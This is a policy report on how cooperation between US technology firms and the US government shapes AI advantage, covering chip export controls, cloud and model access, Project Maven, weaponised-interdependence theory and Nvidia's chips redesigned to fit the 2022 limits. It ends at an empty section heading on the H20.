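# Cooperation between US technology firms and the US government, and its effect on AI advantage

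## How states obtain frontier AI, and how Washington can reach each route

American companies design most of the specialised chips used to train and run frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They also own most of the data centres that house those chips and build most of the leading models. Governments and businesses elsewhere therefore get much of their frontier AI from a few US firms. Those firms are subject to US export law, which the US government has increasingly used since 2018 to decide which foreign buyers may have what. The firms have mostly complied. They have also lobbied, bargained and, at times, volunteered help.

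Whether this cooperation gives the United States an advantage in AI could depend a good deal on which country it is compared with. The United States would have an advantage over China, a rival with its own chips and models, if it had more compute or better models. Its advantage over Germany or the United Arab Emirates, which buy from American firms, would be the power to set terms or cut off supply. The United States might also lead without any cooperation. American firms were strong in chip design long before Washington restricted AI chips, so their large market share is weak evidence that cooperation produced the lead.

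### Three ways to get a model

Suppose a health ministry outside the United States and China wants an AI system that can read millions of patient records. It can buy AI chips, install them in its own data centre and run a model there. It can rent similar chips by the hour from a cloud provider, a company that gives customers access to computers in its data centres over a network. Or it can open an account with a developer such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and send the records to the developer's service for answers, in which case it holds neither the chips nor the model. Each option has a lower upfront cost than the one before but gives the ministry less control. Chips already in its racks are hard to repossess, while a provider can end a cloud contract and a developer can close an account overnight.

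The routes depend on one another, because a model service runs in a data centre and a data centre runs on chips. A limit on chips therefore also affects data centres and model services. Flynn (2026), in *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*, told a US Senate committee that regulating models would also affect the chip market, by changing how cloud companies allocate computing power. Flynn spoke for the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association of 80 technology companies.

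Compute, the processing power used to train or run AI models, is the easiest of these layers for governments to control. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual reasons. Compute is detectable because training takes large buildings and a lot of electricity, excludable because a government can keep chips from a buyer, and quantifiable because operations can be counted. Training data and algorithms lack these properties, and anyone can copy them as files, whereas only a few factories in the world can make advanced chips.

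### Who supplies each route

Nvidia, a Californian company, is by far the largest seller of AI chips. Analysts now measure chip sales in equivalents of the H100, the Nvidia chip that AI developers used most in 2023 and 2024. Nvidia shipped the equivalent of 2.96 million H100s in the last quarter of 2025, about 65.5% of the total in Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of the biggest sellers. Google followed with 976,000, then AMD with 226,000, Amazon with 221,000 and the Chinese company Huawei with 132,000. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI, explains that the conversion divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips.

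On those figures, American designers supplied about 97% of the compute that the five companies shipped. The chart leaves out smaller designers, some of them Chinese, so the true share is a little lower. A state that wants to own its chips has fewer than five suppliers to choose from, because Google was still the only direct customer for its own chip in 2025 and Amazon puts its chips in its own cloud. Without those two, Nvidia's share is about 89%, AMD's 7% and Huawei's 4%. Epoch's high estimate for a single chip is roughly twice its low estimate, but the gap between Nvidia and Huawei is far too wide for that uncertainty to matter. Huawei makes weaker chips and fewer of them, and *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts its total output of compute at roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

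Chip sales in the current year matter more than chips already installed because the stock grows quickly. Available compute has multiplied by about 3.3 each year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip production*. At that rate, about 70% of the AI compute that exists at the end of a year was added during that year. A state that loses access to new chips for a year therefore falls behind quickly, even if it keeps every chip it has.

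Most of the chips go to American buyers. Epoch estimated in October 2026 that the United States had acquired 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022, and 78% in the first half of 2026 (reported in 何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China had about 18% of the chips but only about 10% of the compute, because it relies on weaker chips. All other countries together have between a tenth and a fifth of the compute.

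Cloud computing is less concentrated, though the leaders are again American. Worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure reached $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon Web Services took 26% of it, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures in Haranas (2026), *Cloud Market Share Q3*. Oracle and China's Alibaba had 4% each. These shares cover every kind of cloud service, including ordinary storage and databases, so they are only a rough guide to who can rent out AI chips. Ownership of the chips is a closer measure. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But that figure includes compute that is not for rent, since Google and Meta keep much of theirs for their own products. American firms hold a large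 share of rentable AI compute by either measure, though neither gives the exact share.

Models have no common unit like the H100 equivalent, so market share means little here. One alternative is to count the developers with enough compute to work at the frontier. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* lists five in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. All are American companies or belong to one. Another is to test the best Chinese model against theirs. In July 2026 the British and American government institutes for AI testing jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to break into, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached 28.5. Given 41 known flaws in a widely used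 piece of browser software, Kimi K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack, while the most capable closed models managed it for about twenty. The tests covered only hacking, and the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results show what those models could do without restrictions, not what a customer could buy.

Kimi K3 also matters because it is an open-weight model. Moonshot publishes the trained parameters, so a state with enough compute can run the model without an account with any developer, American or Chinese. The state still needs chips. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. Storing them fills the memory of 35 H100s, and answering questions requires more. A state that uses an open-weight model therefore doesn't need the third route but still relies on the first two, where American suppliers are strongest.

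### The law behind the routes

Washington's power over these routes rests mainly on the Export Control Reform Act. The act became law on 13 August 2018 and gives permanent authority for the Export Administration Regulations, according to *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018), a guide by the law firm Akin Gump. It also restored the president's statutory authority over exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, according to Congress's research arm, the Congressional Research Service (2021). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the regulations.

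The basic instrument of US export controls is the export licence, which is government permission to send a controlled item or technology to a foreign place or person. Most trade doesn't need one. In 2019, only about $500 million of the $106.6 billion in US exports to China required a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), according to the Congressional Research Service. When a licence is required, officials may start from a presumption of approval, start from a presumption of denial, or decide case by case. An application for AI chips must include a purchase order and the total computing performance of the shipment, and BIS generally limits the licence to the quantity on the order, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. The government therefore knows who the buyer is in each licensed chip sale and how much computing power they are getting.

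Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, who will receive it and how they will use it. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, and advanced AI chips have had their own entry since October 2022. BIS rewrote that entry a year later in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

The Entity List restricts exports by recipient. It names foreign companies and people whose activities BIS judges contrary to US security or foreign policy, and anyone who wants to send them listed dual-use goods, or some other items, needs a licence. Huawei is the best-known company on it. Because BIS lists organisations individually, a company can try to avoid the restrictions by moving business to an unlisted partner or selling off a unit. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) gives the example of Chinese firms that BIS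 added in September 2025 for allegedly passing chipmaking equipment to a company already on the list.

Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, includes China and closes some of that gap. Buyers need a licence for advanced chips if they or their ultimate parent are headquartered in a listed country. A data-centre company in Malaysia with a parent in Beijing therefore needs a licence for a chip that a Malaysian-owned company might buy without one. The requirement applies to every destination outside the United States and also covers companies headquartered in Macau, as Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* explains. BIS restated it in guidance that Holland & Knight (2026) summarised in June, warning sellers not to assume that the lapse of a broader worldwide rule exempts them.

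None of this would matter much if US law stopped at the US border, because Taiwanese plants make almost all advanced AI chips. An Nvidia chip can go from a factory in Taiwan to a customer in Dubai without entering the United States. The foreign direct product rule addresses this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* applies US export regulations to a foreign-made item if the item is the "direct product" of specified technology or software, or if the factory that made it, or a major component of that factory, is itself such a product.

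The part of the rule about factories reaches furthest. If a Chinese company designs a chip with no American help, and a Taiwanese plant makes it with machines built on the specified American technology, the chip can still come under US rules. In 2020 BIS extended the rule to any firm that used US technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei. Whether a sale then needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the use, as it does for a chip shipped from California.

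All these tools rely on published rules or lists, which take time to write and which lawyers can study for loopholes. When BIS wants to move faster, it can send an is-informed letter, which privately tells one company of an unacceptable risk, for example of diversion (controlled chips reaching a buyer or country not allowed to have them). The company then needs a licence for the sales the letter describes. A deputy assistant secretary or a designee can sign the letter, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash Key Takeaways New BIS Restrictions AI Chips China*. Nvidia and AMD each received one in 2022 (McPherson, 2022). Competitors that receive no letter have no new duty, and the public usually learns of a letter only when a listed company has to tell its shareholders.

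These powers fit the first route best, since buying a chip from abroad involves an export. Renting is harder to control because the renter imports nothing, and remote access, the use of chips in another country's data centre over a network, need not involve any shipment after the data centre opens. According to Ansari, the chip controls rest on the assumption that someone can stop a restricted party from getting the same compute through the cloud, but they provide no means of doing so. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, also note that the controls did not prevent users in a restricted country from renting chips offshore, unless those users were under sanctions themselves. The government can, however, attach conditions to the licence that a cloud company may need to send chips to each new data centre abroad.

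The third route is the cheapest for a foreign government and the one Washington can cut off fastest. The US government can treat the model itself as a controlled technology, as it did in June 2026, when it required Anthropic to get licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a producing state can now withdraw such access within days, from allies as well as rivals.

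### How the rules measure a chip

A rule against "powerful chips" needs a number, and the one BIS uses is total processing performance, or TPP. Del Sozzo and colleagues give the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate, the basic step of AI arithmetic, multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula multiplies by 2 because each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations. Bit length is the number of bits used to represent each number in the calculation.

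An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's figure already counts multiplication and addition as separate operations, so it doesn't need to be doubled, and the TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. At 8 bits the same chip performs about twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so the TPP hardly changes. Without the bit length in the formula, a seller could make a chip look stronger or weaker by choosing which precision to quote. If the TPP differs between precisions, the rules use the highest. They also count only "dense" calculations, which excludes a shortcut that skips zeros and would double the H100's score.

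One of the limits in the chip rules is a TPP of 4,800, and the H100 has more than three times that. TPP is useful for licensing because it can be added up across a shipment, so a thousand H100s come to about 15.8 million. It is a rougher measure of a chip's value to an AI developer. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that it leaves out the size and speed of the chip's memory, which can limit a model as much as slow arithmetic does. A designer who has to keep TPP low can still improve the memory.

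### Required, bargained and volunteered

When an American company acts in line with US policy, it may be obeying the law, keeping its side of a bargain or acting voluntarily. Obeying the law reveals little about whether the company wants to cooperate, since it would face penalties otherwise. A bargain requires each side to give something, and either may want to renegotiate. Voluntary help requires the least from the government, but the company can stop giving it.

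In April 2025 the government told Nvidia and AMD that they would need licences to export certain AI chips to China. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025) reported that Nvidia disclosed the notice in a filing with the US securities regulator. One of the chips was the H20, which Nvidia had designed to satisfy earlier US limits. The government said it worried that buyers might use the H20 in a Chinese supercomputer or divert it to one. Nvidia had no choice, since the law requires this kind of cooperation.

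In August, BIS approved sales of the H20 and a comparable AMD chip on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. Former officials immediately pointed out that the Export Control Reform Act forbids the government to charge a fee in connection with a licence. One of them, Kendler, called the legal authority for the arrangement "murky" in Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025). The government was able to make this deal only because it had imposed a licence requirement in April.

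Flynn's testimony describes voluntary help. Frontier models had become good at finding flaws in software, and some developers gave early access to operators of critical infrastructure, makers of important software and security firms so that they could repair their systems before attackers struck. Anthropic's programme was called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI's was called Trusted Access. The programmes mostly benefited other companies directly, but they served a purpose that the government shared, and an executive order of June 2026 set up a framework for this kind of collaboration. Flynn was speaking for the industry and had reason to present it as a willing partner. However, he also told the senators that his association opposed a bill that would compel companies to track the chips they export. He accepted that a company might have good commercial reasons to verify a chip's location, but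 he argued that a government mandate would make foreign customers believe that Washington controlled the American products they had bought.

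## 2018 to 2021: company cooperation becomes a national-security question

A company that helps the government voluntarily can also stop, as Google did in 2018. The US Defense Department had started Project Maven in 2017 to bring machine learning into military work, beginning with drone video. The project's software analysed surveillance footage as one step in choosing targets. Google agreed in September 2017 to supply AI tools for the project, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

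The Intercept (2018) reported that Google's executives described the Maven contract as a $9 million programme, but that the company expected it to eventually bring in $250 million a year. Even the larger sum would have been only about 0.2% of the 2017 revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which was $111 billion. Maven mattered to Google mainly as a way into government cloud computing, a market where Amazon was already established.

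In April 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, opposing the project (Castelino, 2018, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*). Several resigned. On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019. Google then published AI principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

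Maven survived because other contractors, including Palantir, took on the work, and Google kept looking for other Pentagon projects. The direct damage to the military was therefore slight. Officials had more reason to worry about the precedent. In about two months, a few thousand employees had pressured one of the world's best AI companies into leaving a military programme, and no law obliged the company to stay.

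The comparison with China made US companies' refusals to help the military look worse. General Joseph Dunford, then the most senior US military officer, warned that Google's activities in China could benefit the Chinese military even if its partners there were civilian. Vice President Mike Pence said that companies in China had to share their technology with the military "by law and presidential fiat". If both were right, an American company could refuse to help its own military while indirectly helping China's, but a Chinese company could not refuse to help its own.

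### What China's military-civil fusion requires

Pence was referring to military-civil fusion, a Chinese policy that aims to let the civilian and defence economies share people, money and inventions. The most detailed examination of his claim is *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a brief from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The brief traces the policy to the early 1980s, long before Xi Jinping made it a national strategy. It counts more than 35 investment funds created to support it since 2015, with anticipated funding of over $68.5 billion, though some may not have raised or spent what they announced.

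The brief found no Chinese law that requires companies to take part in military-civil fusion. The investor Peter Thiel had claimed that a constitutional amendment required all research in China to go to the military. He appears to have confused the national constitution with the Communist Party's charter, which has listed fusion among the party's strategies since 2017. Other Chinese laws do impose broad duties to protect national security, and officials can pressure companies without citing any law. But companies sometimes resist. When a regulator asked the ride-hailing company Didi for user data, it supplied paper printouts, which were much harder to use than digital files.

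Chinese experts estimated in 2019 that only 2% of the country's private high-tech companies did defence work, mostly in supporting roles, up from less than 1% in 2010. State-owned arms makers had monopolies to protect, licensing was slow, and private companies could often earn more from civilian customers. Companies with foreign investors, including many of the leading technology firms, couldn't get licences at all. *China's Military-Civil Fusion and Military Procurement* (2021) suggests that the low share may be another example of China's difficulty in bringing market forces into its state sector.

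The policy could still harm the United States. Elsa Kania, who co-wrote the CNAS brief, still regarded fusion as a "consequential component" of China's strategy two years later, and thought it might have most effect in newer fields such as AI (Kania (2023), in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*). A count of companies could understate this effect, since one large AI developer may matter more than a thousand small suppliers. Baidu, for example, reportedly worked with a state defence-electronics company on AI for military command. Several hundred Chinese universities also took military funding, taught military students or did defence research. There is strong evidence against a general legal duty to cooperate, but it is much less clear how much China's military has gained in AI.

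Chinese analysts admired the American arrangement. According to the CNAS brief, they considered the United States the most "fused" country.

### The commission and the cloud contracts

Congress responded in August 2018 by creating the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body to advise Congress and the president, in the same defence act that contained the Export Control Reform Act. The defence act accompanied an increase in AI defence investment from $16 million to $93.1 million, according to *Who will govern artificial intelligence* (Leung, 2019), an Oxford doctoral thesis on how states, firms and researchers compete over important technologies.

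The commission had close ties to the industry. Its chair, Eric Schmidt, was a former chief executive of Google. Its vice-chair, Robert Work, had signed the memorandum that established Project Maven when he was deputy secretary of defence. Other members held senior posts at Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google.

The commission's final report, published in March 2021, concluded that the United States was unprepared to defend itself or compete in an age of AI. The commissioners wanted the military to be ready to use AI widely by 2025 and federal spending on non-defence AI research to reach $32 billion a year by 2026. They also recommended staying at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking, partly by coordinating limits on chipmaking machines with Japan and the Netherlands. They proposed to win companies over mainly through funding and easier government purchasing. The commissioners'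 employers stood to gain from such measures, so the report is weaker evidence that the measures were necessary.

In 2018 the Pentagon invited bids for JEDI, a cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years, which it intended to give to a single provider. Google withdrew that October because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its new AI principles, and because it lacked some of the required security certifications. Microsoft beat Amazon for the contract in October 2019. Amazon sued, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021 after a long delay in court.

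In December 2022 the Pentagon instead chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for a joint contract worth up to $9 billion, under which the four compete for individual orders. The Pentagon could now turn to another supplier if one refused a job, and a losing bidder had less reason to sue. Google's selection came less than five years after the Maven protests. Google then dropped its public pledge on weapons in February 2025 and allowed the military to use its models on classified networks in 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

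### Chokepoints and panopticons

These disputes were about whether companies would work for their own country's military. A state can also gain power from the services its companies provide to the rest of the world. *Weaponised interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), is the best-known account of how this works.

They describe the world economy as a set of networks, each made up of nodes, such as banks or data centres, and the ties between them. If newcomers tend to connect to the nodes that already have the most ties, a few nodes become hubs with very many ties, and most traffic passes through them. Companies build hubs because they are efficient, but a government with authority over a hub can use it for quite different purposes.

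One such use is the chokepoint effect, which means cutting others off from the hub or penalising them for using it. The other is the panopticon effect, which means collecting information from what passes through it. The term comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one observer could watch everyone inside.

Both effects require the state to have physical or legal control over the hub and domestic institutions that let it use that control, such as a regulator with the right legal powers. If several states share control of the hubs, they may have to act together.

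Farrell and Newman tested the theory on two networks in which the conditions differed. The first was SWIFT, a messaging system that banks use to send each other payment instructions. It opened in 1973 as a cooperative of European and American banks, and by 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. Its headquarters are near Brussels, so the US government needed European help to make full use of it. With that help, it could both monitor the network's data and have banks cut off. The US Treasury examined SWIFT data for terrorist finance after the attacks of September 2001, and SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 after the European Union adopted sanctions.

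The United States could monitor other countries' internet traffic but could not easily cut them off from the internet. About 97% of intercontinental traffic travelled through roughly 300 cables, and many of the main exchanges and companies were American. "This is a home game for us," said Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. The agency could legally compel technology companies to hand over records on foreigners, and it also collected data from telecommunications companies. But the government had no comparable power to make American internet companies shut out other states. Successive administrations also thought an open internet served American interests better.

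Washington had different options on the internet than in finance, although American economic and military strength was the same in both cases. This suggests that size alone does not explain coercive power.

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye argued that dependence tends to be mutual, and that the advantage of the best-connected states should shrink as new links fill the gaps in the network. Farrell and Newman reply that hubs are hard to displace because a competitor has to persuade many users to move at once. They accept that users will leave if staying does them more harm than good.

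The theory seems to fit AI chips fairly well, because there are few suppliers and US export law reaches far. But Farrell and Newman's detailed evidence concerns messages, which stop as soon as a user loses the connection. Chips that a buyer already owns keep working, so a chokepoint should take effect more slowly for chips than for SWIFT, cloud computing or models.

### Four ways cooperation can help a state

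These cases suggest four ways a state could benefit from cooperative companies. It could use new technology first, deny it to others, see what others are doing, or trade access for something it wants. Each depends on an assumption that could be false.

Maven would have given the US military early access to Google's tools. This helps only if the military can put a technology to good use before its rivals get something similar. The advantage is lost if the company refuses to cooperate, if rivals catch up quickly, or if the military is slow to adopt what it has bought. Slow adoption may be the most neglected of these risks. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, interviewed in Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race* (2025), argues from past industrial revolutions that technological leadership depends less on inventing something than on spreading it widely through the economy. His cases concern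 whole economies over decades, so they don't show how much a head start of a few months is worth in, for example, cyber operations. But they suggest that a contract with the best developer is of little value to an organisation that can't change how it works.

Denial, the power to cut others off, works only if they have no good substitute and can't build one in time. It would be hard to use in the oil market, which, as Farrell and Newman note, has so many sellers that no single point controls it. Denial can also encourage the target to find substitutes. When the United States cut off the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE from American suppliers in 2018, China's government began to seriously reconsider its dependence on foreign chips. Denial might still be worthwhile if substitutes take ten years to develop, but not if they take two.

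Cooperation matters even though the state can compel it. BIS can forbid a sale, but the seller usually knows more about its customers and is better placed to notice a suspicious order. A company that follows only the letter of the law may not check carefully. Even a well-intentioned company may lack the means to comply precisely. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how, under the licence requirement of June 2026, Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones and had to disable its two best models for everyone.

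A cloud provider may be able to see which customers are using unusual amounts of compute, and an AI developer may be able to see what users ask its models to do. A government benefits only if the activity it cares about passes through such a company, the company is willing or obliged to share what it sees, and users can't easily hide or leave. After Edward Snowden, a former contractor, exposed the National Security Agency's surveillance programmes in 2013, the US government had to limit some of its surveillance and reassure its allies. The agency had also tapped the links over which Google moved data between countries, without Google's knowledge. A government can therefore sometimes get this information without a company's cooperation, but taking it secretly can make companies less willing to cooperate later.

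*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) defines weaponized interdependence in terms of "bargaining advantage", which a state can have without ever cutting anyone off. Suppose a country wants 100,000 advanced chips. Before approving the sale, Washington could ask the country to protect the chips from theft or to stop buying equipment from Huawei. This works only if the country wants the chips enough to accept the terms, and believes that Washington will block the sale if it refuses and allow continued supply if it complies. The country has less reason to believe the threat if a company lobbies openly for the sale, or to believe the promise if Washington changes the terms every year.

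A state can't get the full benefit of all four at once. If it cuts a country off completely, it can no longer watch that country's use of American systems, and it has little left to threaten to withhold. If it keeps selling to preserve its influence, it also makes the buyer more capable. Much of the later argument about selling AI chips to China was about this choice.

Farrell and Newman thought the most serious threat to American network power would come from European allies, which control some hubs and could plausibly build alternatives. China and Russia already had reasons to reduce their dependence. European governments had largely tolerated American pressure because they gained more from the system than they lost, but that could change if Washington used the system against their core interests.

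### Do companies use national security for their own ends?

Critics argue that technology companies exaggerate the rivalry with China because doing so is profitable. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says opponents of regulation have repeatedly invoked an AI "arms race", including in fights over a federal privacy law and a 2022 package of antitrust bills aimed at large technology companies. More recently, according to AI Now, the same argument has helped the industry win investment and subsidies. OpenAI has presented looser copyright rules for AI training as a matter of national security.

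Technology companies have an incentive to emphasize their value to the nation when they face antitrust scrutiny, and some advisers openly encourage it. JD Supra's *AI Trends For 2026*, a legal commentary, advises them to include "a compelling narrative about national value" in their antitrust strategy.

A self-serving claim can still be true. A company's sincerity is better judged by what it does when security costs it money. AI Now itself points out that export controls closed a large market to American chip companies, and that Nvidia and Oracle were deeply unhappy about them. Companies seem to invoke security most readily when it supports what they already want. That gives officials good reason to discount what companies say about China, but it is a weaker objection to export controls, which companies have to obey whether they believe in them or not.

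The antitrust question is harder because both sides make security arguments. Defenders of large technology companies say the United States needs firms big enough to match China's. Opponents say competition produces more innovation and gives the military more choice. Gail Slater, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Trump, said in a speech reported by PYMNTS that "national champions are too often national chokepoints." Laskai and Foster (2024) accept that size has security advantages but argue that, over time, concentrated economic power can undermine a country's ability to pursue its national interest.

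Past cases give some idea of how governments resolve such conflicts. O'Keefe's *How Will National Security Considerations Affect Antitrust Decisions in AI* examined eleven American episodes between 1916 and 2015. In seven of them, security or foreign policy conflicted with economic considerations. Security generally prevailed in all four of the conflicts that began between 1940 and 1972. Economic considerations prevailed in two of the three since then, including the break-up of AT&T. O'Keefe, who worked at OpenAI, warns that the sample is small and that secrecy may have hidden other cases.

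Security arguments still helped the chip designer Qualcomm fight an antitrust case. In 2019 a court ordered the company to change how it licensed its patents, after the Federal Trade Commission sued it for harming competition. The Justice Department sided with Qualcomm, arguing that the order would reduce the company's research spending and help China in 5G mobile networks. An appeals court suspended the order, partly on security grounds, and ruled for Qualcomm in 2020.

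O'Keefe's study also bears on what Washington could have done about Google in 2018. Under US antitrust law, a company acting alone may generally choose its customers, so refusing to work for the Pentagon isn't by itself an offence. O'Keefe found only one case of the government actively using antitrust law for an unrelated foreign-policy goal, when it revived a case against the United Fruit Company in 1953. Officials more often treated companies leniently for such reasons. The government is therefore more likely to use antitrust to favour cooperative companies than to punish the others.

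The cloud contracts modestly support Slater's view, since the Pentagon did better with four suppliers than with one. But they don't show that smaller companies would serve it equally well. Only a handful of firms can afford the data centres that frontier AI needs, and if they were broken up, none of the pieces might be able to afford them. This suggests that the military benefits from having several large suppliers, and so has no reason to shield any one of them from competition.

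Another objection is that these companies don't really belong to any one country. Leung describes the leading developers of AI as global corporations whose motives are "commercial first and foremost", with national interests secondary. Google had staff and customers around the world, and many of its researchers saw themselves as part of an international community, so there was no particular reason to expect them to share the Pentagon's priorities.

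However, the same global reach makes the companies useful to Washington, because it gives them foreign customers whom the government can cut off, observe or bargain over. The government therefore has an interest in US companies selling widely abroad, even though those sales give the companies reasons to oppose its restrictions.

Leung expected the government to gain the upper hand. The thesis compared AI with aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography, and found that as such a technology matures, the state repeatedly tries to stop companies and researchers from passing it to foreign adversaries. Leung therefore predicted in 2019 that AI companies would face more pressure to serve national defence, that researchers would lose political influence despite the recent protests, and that the government would make more use of export controls. Google's return to military work fits the first two predictions.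 The third began to come true in October 2022, when BIS restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China.

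## 2022 and 2023: limits on chips, and chips redesigned to meet them

Until October 2022, the United States mostly kept technology from China by listing the companies that couldn't have it. When the first Trump administration put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, suppliers argued that goods they shipped from factories outside the United States weren't US exports. Gregory Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told the magazine The Wire China in 2025 that there was a "massive gap" between the pain officials had promised and the pain they inflicted. The government narrowed the gap in 2020 by extending the foreign direct product rule, but Chinese buyers that weren't on a list could still order the same chips.

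On 7 October 2022, BIS released a rule that required a licence to send chips meeting certain performance criteria to anyone in China, whether a hospital or a weapons laboratory, with a presumption of denial. The rule also covered machines for making advanced chips. Americans needed a licence to help a Chinese factory produce such chips, even if it used non-American equipment.

BIS justified this partly by citing military-civil fusion. The older controls on what Americans could do abroad generally applied only if they knew their work would serve a banned purpose, and BIS argued in the Federal Register that fusion made such purposes harder to detect. CNAS had looked for a Chinese law that forces companies to help the military and found none, but BIS's argument depends only on American sellers being unable to tell where a chip will end up. However, a limit on the whole country also affects many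 buyers with no military connection and gives them a reason to look for another supplier.

BIS put the rule into force within two weeks and asked for comments afterwards. It later explained that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile machines and parts.

### Sullivan's case for the largest possible lead

Three weeks before the rule came out, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, explained the reasoning behind it in a speech, which the White House published as *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). The United States had previously tried to keep a "relative" advantage over competitors in certain technologies. Under this "sliding scale", it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead, so it could sell better products as competitors improved. Sullivan said that the strategic environment had changed and that, because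 technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips were foundational, the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

The argument depends on computing being "foundational". Sullivan called it a "force multiplier", meaning that progress in computing speeds up progress in other fields. A lead in chips could therefore help with weapons design, intelligence and scientific research, whereas a lead in jet engines mostly helps with aircraft.

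Sullivan also cited Russia as evidence. The United States and its allies had restricted technology exports to Russia earlier that year, and he said the Russian military was using chips from dishwashers. He concluded that export controls could be a "new strategic asset" against adversaries. Russia is a weak guide to China, though, because it had only a small chip industry, while China had a large one and, by Sullivan's description, was willing to spend almost without limit.

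A year earlier, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had recommended a lead of at least two generations in chipmaking. Sullivan's goal of a lead "as large as possible" went further and was harder to apply, because it set no point at which officials should stop tightening and no measure of how much lost trade a slightly larger lead was worth. Biden told his staff to keep the controls narrow and "use a scalpel", according to The Wire China. He told them to "go for the jugular" in the wider competition with China.

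The US can pursue a growing lead over China by setting a fixed limit on the performance of chips sold there. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips at 16-bit arithmetic doubled about every 1.43 years. If China can buy only chips below a fixed speed, the gap between those and Nvidia's best chips doubles at the same rate and is about eleven times as large after five years. This assumes that the limit restricts the speed of the chips China can buy, which the 2022 limit did not do.

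### How the A800 passed the 2022 test

Washington had begun with the is-informed letters of August 2022, which covered Nvidia's two best AI chips, the A100 and the new H100. Officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could get the H100, which was about to enter full production. The October rule then turned the restriction into a public test with two conditions. A chip needed a licence if it met both:

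- TPP of 4,800 or more (BIS didn't yet use that name, but the calculation was essentially the same);
- a total data rate of 600 gigabytes per second or more to and from other chips, not counting ordinary memory.

The data rate matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once. Each chip does part of the calculation, then exchanges results with the others before the next step. If the links are slow, the chips spend more of their time waiting. A test that includes link speed is therefore meant to identify chips that work well in large groups. It also excludes most gaming graphics cards, which can compute quickly but don't have fast links.

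BIS seems to have set the limits to cover the A100. The chip performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 312 × 16 = 4,992, 4% above the limit. Its links to other chips run at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the limit.

Nvidia responded with the A800, which has the same TPP as the A100 but links that run at 400 gigabytes per second. A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia could sell the A800 in China without one. Nvidia then adapted the H100 into the H800, which kept the H100's TPP and avoided the licence requirement only because its links were slow. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the silicon in both export versions as basically identical to the originals. Nvidia did also cut the H800's speed at 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for some scientific work but little for AI.

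Slower links are a handicap, but engineers can reduce it by arranging the work so that chips exchange less data. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used H800s for its V3 and R1 models, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026). Del Sozzo and colleagues say it reportedly used a few thousand of them and improved its software to make up for the slower links. BIS had already said in October 2023 that some uncontrolled chips could be nearly as good as the controlled ones for training AI models.

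### Performance density and the H20

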